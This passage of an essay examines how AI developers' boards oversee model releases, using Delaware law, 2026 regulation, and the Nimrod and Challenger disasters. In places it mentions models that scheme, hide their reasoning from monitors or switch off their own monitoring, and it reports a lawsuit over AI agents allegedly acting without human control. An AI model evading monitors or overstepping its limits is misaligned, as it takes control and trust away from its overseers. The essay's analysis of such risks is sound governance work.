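OpenAI put off its own listing until at least 2027, but it was raising money from private investors in the autumn of 2026. The Paypers reports a target valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment. By October, OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters source. Its safety committee could have delayed that release in September. Press accounts of the funding round do not describe any terms about who approves safety decisions.

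### When markets reward caution

An unsafe release can also be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a dangerous capability only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant cost. A board that insists on another two weeks of tests may save the company money if the tests find such a capability before release.

Reputation gives a developer only a limited incentive to be careful on its own, because it does not bear all the damage from its mistakes. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic said that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Because even a careful company may be harmed by another's mistake, developers have a reason to want common rules.

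Insurers could in principle act as another check by charging companies more for weak safeguards or refusing to cover them. Anthropic conceded in its IPO filing that its insurance might not be adequate for claims over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer that excludes catastrophic AI risks has no need to inspect the safety case. The company must then pay for such harm itself, and if the damages exceed its worth, the excess goes uncompensated.

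Customers want a stable supplier as well as a reliable product. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, companies that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 began looking for an alternative, and Anthropic benefited, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. These companies were worried that OpenAI might collapse, not that its model was unsafe. A board that intervenes suddenly may therefore lose customers even if its reasons are good, while one that warns them early of a possible delay might keep them.

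Employees have pushed both for and against caution. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff united against a board that some people saw as the more cautious side. In 2026 David Robinson resigned over the pace of launches, and three dismissed researchers wrote to the board about monitoring. Individual departures can embarrass a company and deprive it of rare expertise, but they don't threaten it with the loss of most of its staff. Safety concerns would influence executives much more if hundreds of engineers shared them and were prepared to leave.

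### Would a company stop if it could not make the case?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that competition would make the strictest kind of safety case unworkable. He considered a scenario in which a company builds an AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts at intellectual work. A "high-assurance" safety case might have to show that the company had less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime. Greenblatt thought a company had less than a 20% chance of making such a case, and that no company was likely to hold back on its own if it failed to.

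Greenblatt argued that the company would first have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model. He thought no company could do this in four years without severely reducing its productivity. The company would also have to rule out scheming. He gave about a 15% chance to an optimistic scenario in which the evidence might bring the probability of scheming down to 3%. The company would then have to cut the risk by a further factor of twelve to reach 0.25%. He saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction through monitoring and containment would be infeasible for a company that had to stay competitive.

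A pause long enough to solve these safety problems would probably last many years, and a company that paused alone would no longer be a frontier developer. Greenblatt didn't think a relatively responsible company should pause alone, because it could use its advanced models to reduce the dangers created by others. He expected companies to accept short delays and spend moderately on safety. He suggested that a company that wanted to bind itself could publish a clear policy and ask its employees to hold it to that policy.

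Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can be useful even if no company ever stops. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* cites Lucas Texeira and colleagues, who value safety cases as "boundary objects", documents that help researchers, engineers and policymakers work together despite their different aims. It also quotes Greenblatt, who accepts that safety cases with looser thresholds could have some effect on companies, though a small one, especially at less responsible companies. Another worry it quotes is that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe instead of trying to find out. Greenblatt often prefers a plain analysis of the risks when a company would go ahead anyway, and Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to this.

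Events in 2026 mostly fit Greenblatt's prediction. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pledge, and the pauses at both companies lasted weeks or months, which was long enough to be costly, but neither company gave up its place at the frontier. His forecast has not really been tested, though, because no company has publicly announced that it failed to make a high-assurance case and then had to decide whether to proceed.

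He allowed for one exception, a pause imposed on everyone by governments or by an agreement between companies. In early 2025 he saw hardly any public interest in this among AI companies. That had changed by late 2026, when Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards that would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. Infocom reports that OpenAI argued such standards would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors, but did not say who would enforce them.

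OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working together on a safety framework. Lawyers warned that coordination among the largest laboratories could break US competition law by restricting output. Dario Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies could use strict safety rules to protect their lead, Infocom reports. This objection is strongest if the leading companies write the standard themselves. Smaller developers would have less to fear if an independent body set the capability level and judged every company's safety case by the same test.

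## Legal duties and government demands on boards

Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's operating company are all Delaware companies. Delaware law requires their directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the most serious risks of the business, but not to judge those risks correctly. Directors who read a safety case, question it and approve a dangerous model would probably not be liable, but they might be if they never arranged to hear about safety. Newer rules in California, New York and Europe require developers to publish safety policies, report incidents or assign responsibility for risk, but none requires a board vote before a model is released.

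### The duty of oversight

The duty goes back to *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid doctors who referred patients to it. The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, thought this claim was weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches it.

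The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank called AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court ruled for the directors anyway, since they had set up a compliance system and received regular reports from it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that improve themselves, sets out the two kinds of failure for which directors can be liable after this decision:

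- They utterly failed to set up a reasonable system for reporting central risks to the board.
- They set up a system but then consciously ignored the warnings it gave them.

In either case, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

Such claims nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty also applies to unlisted developers such as OpenAI.

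In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the suit. Blue Bell's executives reported to the board on operations, but they decided whether to include food safety. As JD Supra explains, the court held that this was not enough for an "essential and mission critical" risk. A board has to require reports on such a risk, because executives who choose what to mention can leave out the worst news.

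### Why most claims still fail

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim sues the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Since directors normally decide whom their company sues, the shareholder must first show that the board could not make that decision fairly, usually because most of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder must support this with specific facts before the court allows access to emails or testimony.

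Bad faith is also much harder to show than carelessness. Directors who were slow, gullible or badly informed have not necessarily acted in bad faith, and most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Directors' legal exposure also depends on the kind of risk. In 2020 attackers corrupted software updates from SolarWinds and used them to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Delaware courts dismissed the claims because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School concludes from the case that directors are safer when a risk looks like an ordinary business risk than when it involves breaking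 the law or ignoring an obvious danger to safety.

### What the Boeing board lacked

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor the aircraft's safety. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let the claim against the directors go ahead. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, she found several things missing at board level:

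- **A responsible committee.** Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, but no committee had the job of monitoring aircraft safety.
- **Time on the agenda.** The directors did not discuss safety regularly, even while Boeing was developing and certifying the 737 MAX.
- **Required reports.** Executives chose what to tell the board, and mostly discussed production and costs.
- **A route for complaints.** Employees' safety concerns had no regular way of reaching the directors.

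Boeing's directors could not rely on federal regulators' certification of the aircraft, because complying with the regulators' requirements did not show that the board had any way of monitoring safety.

Zurn also accepted that the directors had ignored a warning. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reports that the first crash was a "red flag". The board didn't hold a call about it until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem, and the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

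The shareholders could describe all this because they had obtained Boeing's internal records before suing. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits those records with supplying the specific facts that an oversight claim needs. Some of the most damaging evidence was the lack of safety discussion in the board minutes. If a company hands over minutes that contain no discussion of safety, a judge may infer that the directors did not discuss it.

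Boeing's directors settled two months later, so no court decided whether they were liable. Their insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing, and the directors paid nothing themselves. A lead plaintiff called this the largest settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary (2021). The settlement was about 1% of the more than $20 billion the crashes had cost Boeing by then.

Boeing also agreed to changes in how it was run. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by a law firm that represented the shareholders, describes the main ones:

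- an ombudsperson, for five years, to whom employees could take safety concerns
- an additional director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and at least three such directors in all
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board
- mandatory reports from the chief safety and compliance officers to the board's safety committee
- public disclosure of Boeing's safety programmes

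These changes, which came from the largest settlement of its kind, gave the directors more information and expertise. They did not require the board to approve anything, and they gave the safety committee no vote on whether an aircraft was safe enough to fly.

### A board that receives safety cases

A court would have to accept that the safety of an AI developer's models is mission critical before holding its directors to the standard in *Marchand*. According to Stanford Law School, no court has yet done so for self-improving AI, and Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks like risks to physical safety. The argument that model safety is mission critical seems strong for Anthropic, since all its main products depend on its models. Alphabet could reply that it has many other businesses. According to Stanford Law School, this reply would fail if they all rely on AI, because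 one failure could then affect every product.

If a court did accept this and a released model caused great harm, the outcome would depend on what the developer's directors had done beforehand. The table applies the cases to four possible boards, and the last column is an untested prediction.

| What the directors did | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Left executives to decide whether to mention safety | *Marchand*, Boeing | The claim could well survive |
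| Received every safety case, asked questions and approved one that was weak | *Stone* | The claim fails |
| Read in a safety case that the monitoring did not work, and did nothing | Boeing, after the first crash | The claim could survive |
| Had a safety committee that seldom followed up on warnings | *Hughes v. Hu* (2020) | The claim could survive |

In *Hughes v. Hu*, auditors had for years warned the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, an electric vehicle parts maker, about irregular transactions, but the committee had not acted. The judge refused to treat the committee's existence as a defence. An AI developer with an impressive safety committee would have the same problem if the minutes showed that the committee received the same warning every year and did not act.

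The second row matters most for safety cases, because it describes a board that approves something it should have refused. If the directors acted in good faith, judges will not ask whether the evidence supported the approval. An executive can therefore present tests chosen to persuade the board, as Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse, and the directors can accept them with little legal risk. The duty gives directors much more reason to make sure safety cases reach them than to read those cases sceptically.

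The Blue Bell ruling bears on whether executives may choose which safety cases the board sees. Anthropic's executives must send every Risk Report to the board, so the directors don't depend on anyone's judgement about which ones to send. Under OpenAI's published wording, determinations "may be reviewed with" its staff advisory group, which is closer to the system at Blue Bell, where management decided what to report to the board. OpenAI's directors could answer that their Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand any report it wants. That answer would be more convincing if the committee had a standing order to receive every safety case for a High or Critical model.

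Executives have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must watch for problems within their own areas and report serious warnings to the board. This could apply to a developer's head of safety or to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. An officer who learned that a model could switch off its own monitoring and told nobody above them would be at more legal risk than directors who had never heard about it.

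### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company materially affects alongside those of shareholders. This makes it easier for directors to defend refusing to approve a safety case, because they can justify the lost revenue by pointing to the people the model might harm. But directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have wide freedom to make cautious decisions, so the extra protection is modest.

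The status does much less to force directors to refuse. Delaware law gives members of the public no right to sue a company's directors for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. Many investment funds own that much, but few would sue for a decision that reduces the company's profits. A shareholder with a smaller stake could still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

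OpenAI has a stricter rule. When its operating company makes safety and security decisions, it must consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. In principle, OpenAI's directors cannot weigh lost sales against a danger to the public. The rule comes from the agreements with the two attorneys general, who are much more likely than an investor to object if OpenAI breaks it. The SSC is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders, so state officials are the main outsiders who could hold its members to their duties.

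*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure AI safety. The law partly supports this conclusion. It allows directors to put safety first, and requires them to at OpenAI, but the people with the best reason to complain mostly cannot sue if directors fail to do so.

### What shareholders can see

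In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to get the kind of records that had been useful in the Boeing case. Cooley (2025) explains that courts had been granting access to emails, text messages and other informal documents, some of them many years old. The amended law limits most requests to a list of formal records. According to Kennedys, the list includes minutes of board and committee meetings and materials given to the board "in connection with actions taken by the board".

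That phrase could affect whether a safety case is covered. If a board votes on whether to release a model, the safety case it used is on the list. If executives decide and send the directors a copy afterwards, the company could argue that the board took no action and that the safety case is not covered. If that argument succeeded, a board would gain some legal privacy by leaving the decision to executives. Courts have not settled how broadly to read the phrase, and they might treat a decision not to intervene as an action.

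Shareholders must also describe their purpose with "reasonable particularity" and show that the records they seek relate specifically to it, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law* explains. A shareholder who only suspects that a board is approving weak safety cases may be unable to meet these requirements before any harm occurs.

Goodwin (2025) identifies two situations in which a judge may order a company to produce records that are not on the list. The first is when the company lacks formal records it should have, such as minutes. A developer whose directors discuss safety only by phone might therefore have to hand over the messages in which they arranged the calls. The second is when the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that particular records are essential.

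The company may also require that everything it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint. If a shareholder then quotes one alarming sentence from a safety case, the company can show the judge the other 200 pages. This is fair to directors who did their work, since one sentence can mislead, but it also makes a long file useful to directors even if they haven't read it.

### Lawsuits against AI developers in 2026

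As of November 2026, no shareholder is known to have sued the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic over safety oversight, though reporters could have missed a recent filing. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly only in the middle of that month. Shareholders have sued the directors of other AI companies, but mainly over training data.

On 11 November, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 Alphabet directors and officers on the company's behalf, alleging that they adopted an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*, 2026). He also claims that the board ignored red flags and so exposed the company to a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, 2026). The allegations are unproven. The claim about red flags is a typical oversight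 claim, in which the existing lawsuits over copyright and biometric data serve as the warnings.

Another shareholder had sued directors and officers of Microsoft on 30 June. The D&O Diary (2026) describes the case as turning copyright infringement into a breach of directors' duties. *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the complaint covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the computing power Microsoft provided for training models on unlicensed works. Adobe already faced two such suits.

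Copyright suits show that shareholders' lawyers will bring oversight claims over AI when they can point to a law the company may have broken. Until recently, fewer such laws covered AI safety. A board can learn little from these suits about how a judge would treat a safety case.

In a second group of suits, investors accuse companies of misleading them about AI. Cornerstone Research counted 16 of these class actions in 2025 and another 15 in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). In most of them, investors allege that the company exaggerated its use of AI or hid what it cost. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk warnings should help protect it from such suits, as long as it does not overstate what its safety process delivers.

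The 2026 lawsuit closest to the subject of safety cases came from four nonprofit groups, not shareholders. In November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI companies, and OpenAI's operating company and foundation. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, including the attack on Hugging Face, access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a California court to order changes in the companies' conduct.

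Even if the groups lose, their complaint gives the boards of those companies a list of incidents. Directors who receive it and never ask management about the incidents would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned them.

### What public rules ask of boards

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed terms on boards. A developer can follow the code voluntarily to show that it complies with the binding EU AI Act. Those that sign must allocate four responsibilities for severe risks across the company:

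- **Oversight** of the whole process of assessing and reducing risk. A board committee can do this, or another "suitable independent body" such as a council.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives in charge of the work that creates them, such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring**, led by at least one executive who is not in charge of that work. This could be a chief risk officer.
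- **Assurance**, by internal auditors or outsiders who tell the overseeing body whether the process works.

This is close to the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend, and to Schuett's three lines with a board above them. But the overseeing body's job is to oversee the process, so a signatory can comply without giving that body a vote on any model. Because councils are mentioned, a body like Google DeepMind's could also qualify, although a council led by the laboratory's own executives may not count as independent.

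California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, if Zvi's figure is right.

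SB 53 mentions directors only in its rules on internal reporting. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who discovers a skipped safety review can therefore alert directors without approaching one in person. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it.

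Although its fines are small, the California statute may strengthen oversight claims against directors. In the SolarWinds case, the shareholders could not identify a clear legal duty that the directors had ignored. In California, a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework is breaking the law. OpenAI's framework promises to present material changes to the SSC, so skipping that step might violate the statute as well as company policy. Directors who knew and did nothing would then have a weaker defense against an oversight claim.

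New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the California law. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and generally report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws let each company decide who approves a release.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can check whether a developer did what it had promised. None of the assessors working inside OpenAI has agreed to do this. As with those assessors' work, the audits' usefulness to a board largely depends on what reaches the directors and when. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state measures OpenAI has supported. He also endorses California's AB 1405, a bill on the registration and independence of AI auditors that had passed the legislature by 9 September.

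The White House Accord on Super Intelligence places more demands on boards than the state laws do, but courts cannot enforce it and agencies cannot fine companies for ignoring it. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

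OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so the accord probably changes less for them than for the other signatories. It could still have some indirect legal effect. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that American courts can use voluntary standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A person harmed by a model could argue that a developer without an external auditor failed to take a precaution its own chief executive had publicly accepted.

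Congress had not passed a national law on frontier AI when Lehane wrote on 9 September. Until Congress acts, he wrote, frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks. He described several proposals as "now taking shape" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. OpenAI wanted common requirements for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, but his outline did not require boards to approve releases.

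### The government as approver of GPT-5.6

A government can gain effective control over a release without any such law. In June 2026, when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, the Trump administration asked it to begin with a small group of partners. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites a report by The Information. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

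The review was formally voluntary. It seems to have stemmed from a recent executive order that invited companies to submit new models for checks, especially on cybersecurity. The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies agreed.

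OpenAI had good reason to take the warning seriously, because the government had just forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline after release. Anthropic had reportedly worked with officials beforehand to look for security flaws, and those officials did not object when it announced its plans. A company therefore could not be sure that the rest of the government agreed just because one part had not objected.

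Officials tested GPT-5.6 and raised concerns, and OpenAI made "many changes" in response, Altman told CNBC. The administration agreed in the second week of July, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, NDTV reports. The White House denied that this was an approval, since companies submit their models voluntarily.

During the preview, only customers whom government officials had approved got access. In the earlier table of roles, this counts as deciding, a stronger role than the veto held by OpenAI's own SSC. OpenAI's chief executive and board kept the formal authority to release GPT-5.6 at any time, but in practice authority had shifted to the officials, less because of what they knew about the model than because of what they had recently done to Anthropic.

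The government had some advantages as an approver. Officials did not stand to profit from the release, could draw on expertise in cyberattacks, and changed the model before it reached the public, which no board is known to have done in 2026. But outsiders don't know what standard the officials applied, what evidence would have satisfied them, or whether anyone wrote down their reasons. The executive order emphasised cybersecurity, so officials could have approved a model with other dangers they hadn't examined. Altman told the government that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term arrangement.

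The main risk for a board is relying too much on the government's agreement. Directors might reasonably count a federal test as evidence about cyber risk, but they would be repeating the mistake of Boeing's directors if they treated it as a reason not to look into safety themselves.

### Better evidence or a defence file

Since *Marchand*, lawyers have told boards to ask for evidence about safety and to record that they asked. *AI Safety*, a 2024 memo by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, advises directors to ask whether management tested an AI tool before deploying it. After the Boeing decision, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) said that, for litigation, it is perhaps even more important to document oversight in a form the company can show to shareholders.

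This advice clearly improves safety at a company that has no system for reporting on it. The directors will set up a committee, put safety on the agenda and demand regular reports, and some directors will then learn something that changes their minds. Kierans and colleagues also cite research among judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of good governance can lower a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

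The effect is less clear at a company that already has a committee and regular safety cases. Its directors already have most of the legal protection they can get, so a tougher review adds little. It may even add some risk, because it produces written doubts that a shareholder could later call red flags. For example, an engineer might write in a draft, "We don't know whether the monitor would catch a model that hides its reasoning," while a lawyer might prefer, "We have found no evidence that the monitor fails in such cases." Both sentences could be true, but only the first would prompt a director to ask for another experiment.

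Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The comparison is suggestive, but those researchers studied a system of regulation, and no known study has measured how legal advice changes AI developers' safety cases.

Delaware's rules on records give directors and executives a reason to argue by email or phone and keep the minutes bland, because shareholders can usually get minutes but not emails. Boards still need minutes, because without them a judge can order the company to hand over more records, and their absence suggests that no discussion took place. Deleting emails is also dangerous, because shareholders can usually demand them once a claim survives dismissal, and a company that has destroyed evidence is in serious trouble.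 Legal pressure is therefore more likely to give a board too many cautiously worded documents than too few.

The written dissent that OpenAI introduced for training runs shows how a company could make it harder for lawyers to remove every doubt from a file, because the file has to include the case against going ahead. An unanswered dissent would help someone suing the directors, while a dissent followed by a new test and a narrower plan would help to defend them. If the SSC asked to see the dissent and the answer together, the directors would have the same reason as their lawyers to insist on a good answer.

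## Approvals that failed: the Nimrod aircraft and the Challenger launch

In 2004 BAE Systems handed the British Ministry of Defence its work on a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, with 40% of the hazards still open. The ministry's team signed it off. Two years later one of the aircraft caught fire in flight and all 14 people on board died. The night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching. The officials who gave the final approval did not know the engineers had objected. All seven people on board died. Official investigators later published who had known what in both cases, in far more detail than anyone has published about a decision by an AI developer.

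### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the crew of Nimrod XV230 received a fire warning just after refuelling in flight over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded six minutes later. The government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, explains that fuel had met a pipe at around 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The designers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

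The safety case that the ministry and its contractors produced between 2001 and 2005 was the best chance to notice this. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides most of the blame for missing it among three organisations.

BAE Systems wrote the first two of the safety case's three parts. The ministry had chosen the company as the original manufacturer, so the company was assessing designs it had inherited. When it handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and for many of them it recommended only further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the number of unresolved hazards from its customer and gave the impression at the handover meetings that the job was finished. The ministry therefore did not get even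 the honest reporting that Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes.

The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* identifies a QinetiQ manager whose job was to make sure the company did not sign off anything it shouldn't.

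The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group within the ministry that looked after the aircraft, was the approving body. It gave the project to a fairly junior person and accepted the reports without reading them carefully. The team then wrote the third part of the safety case, which had to deal with the hazards BAE Systems had left unresolved. This gave it a second chance to catch the fire risk, but it rated H73 "Tolerable". A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the team finished, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

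### "Safe anyway"

All three organisations had the time and money to do a better job. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. But almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When people already assume an aircraft is safe, writing its safety case becomes a formality. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

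The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Less than half of it came after the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and the RAF had been flying the ageing fleet much harder since the late 1990s. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have pointed some of this out, but they had no part in the safety case and very few knew it existed.

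Pressure to cut costs made matters worse. The ministry's logistics organisation had orders to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 people got ahead by managing their budgets, whereas earlier they had needed a firm grasp of airworthiness.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this as support for the method, provided that people use it well. BAE Systems replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and investigators disagreed about where the fuel came from. They had much less doubt that a hot duct ignited it, and the safety case had left that hazard open. Nobody can know whether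 the ministry would have paid to fix the duct or grounded the fleet if it had read about the danger in 2004.

### What Haddon-Cave wanted instead

Haddon-Cave kept the safety case but wanted to rename it a "Risk Case", since its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The new name would also change the writer's task. Somebody asked to show that an aircraft is safe looks for supporting evidence, while somebody asked to list its risks has to look for trouble. He made several other recommendations:

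- The armed forces or their regulator should write the case themselves, and not hand the work to industry.
- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role in it.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks.
- The case should be short, proportionate and easy to understand.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, had seen too many thick, glossy documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and too many auditors who checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaints years earlier at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Internal audit of the kind Schuett proposes for AI developers could have the same weakness, since an auditor who checks only the process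 can miss a bad argument. In the Nimrod's case, however, even a routine check of the paperwork would have found the open hazards.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected the other four, including the new name. The government created the authority in April 2010 to regulate military flying, and the authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod to illustrate common mistakes.

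### How NASA approved a launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, to keep hot gas from escaping. Challenger broke apart because the seals failed in one joint of the right-hand booster. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* sets out the Flight Readiness Review that should have caught the problem. Approval rose through four levels:

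1. **Level IV:** each contractor certified in writing that its part was ready. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, signed on 9 January.
2. **Level III:** NASA's project managers reviewed the certificates. Lawrence Mulloy, of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, was responsible for the boosters.
3. **Level II:** Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center, reviewed all the parts of the shuttle.
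4. **Level I:** Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the final review on 15 January, about two weeks before the launch.

A management team then took over for the last 48 hours before launch and asked to be told about any new problem. Nobody who built a part of the shuttle could also authorise the flight, a separation of roles that Fama and Jensen favour.

But Moore and Aldrich mostly saw what the levels below passed up to them. Since 1982 NASA had classed the booster joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged backup O-ring, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with the problem unresolved. He could also waive the constraint, and he did so six times in a row. Moore and Aldrich knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone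 and that the records of the review would show it, but the commission searched them and found no mention of the O-rings.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. This worried Thiokol's engineers in Utah, because cold rubber is stiffer and might not seal the joint in time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past them and blackened the grease behind them.

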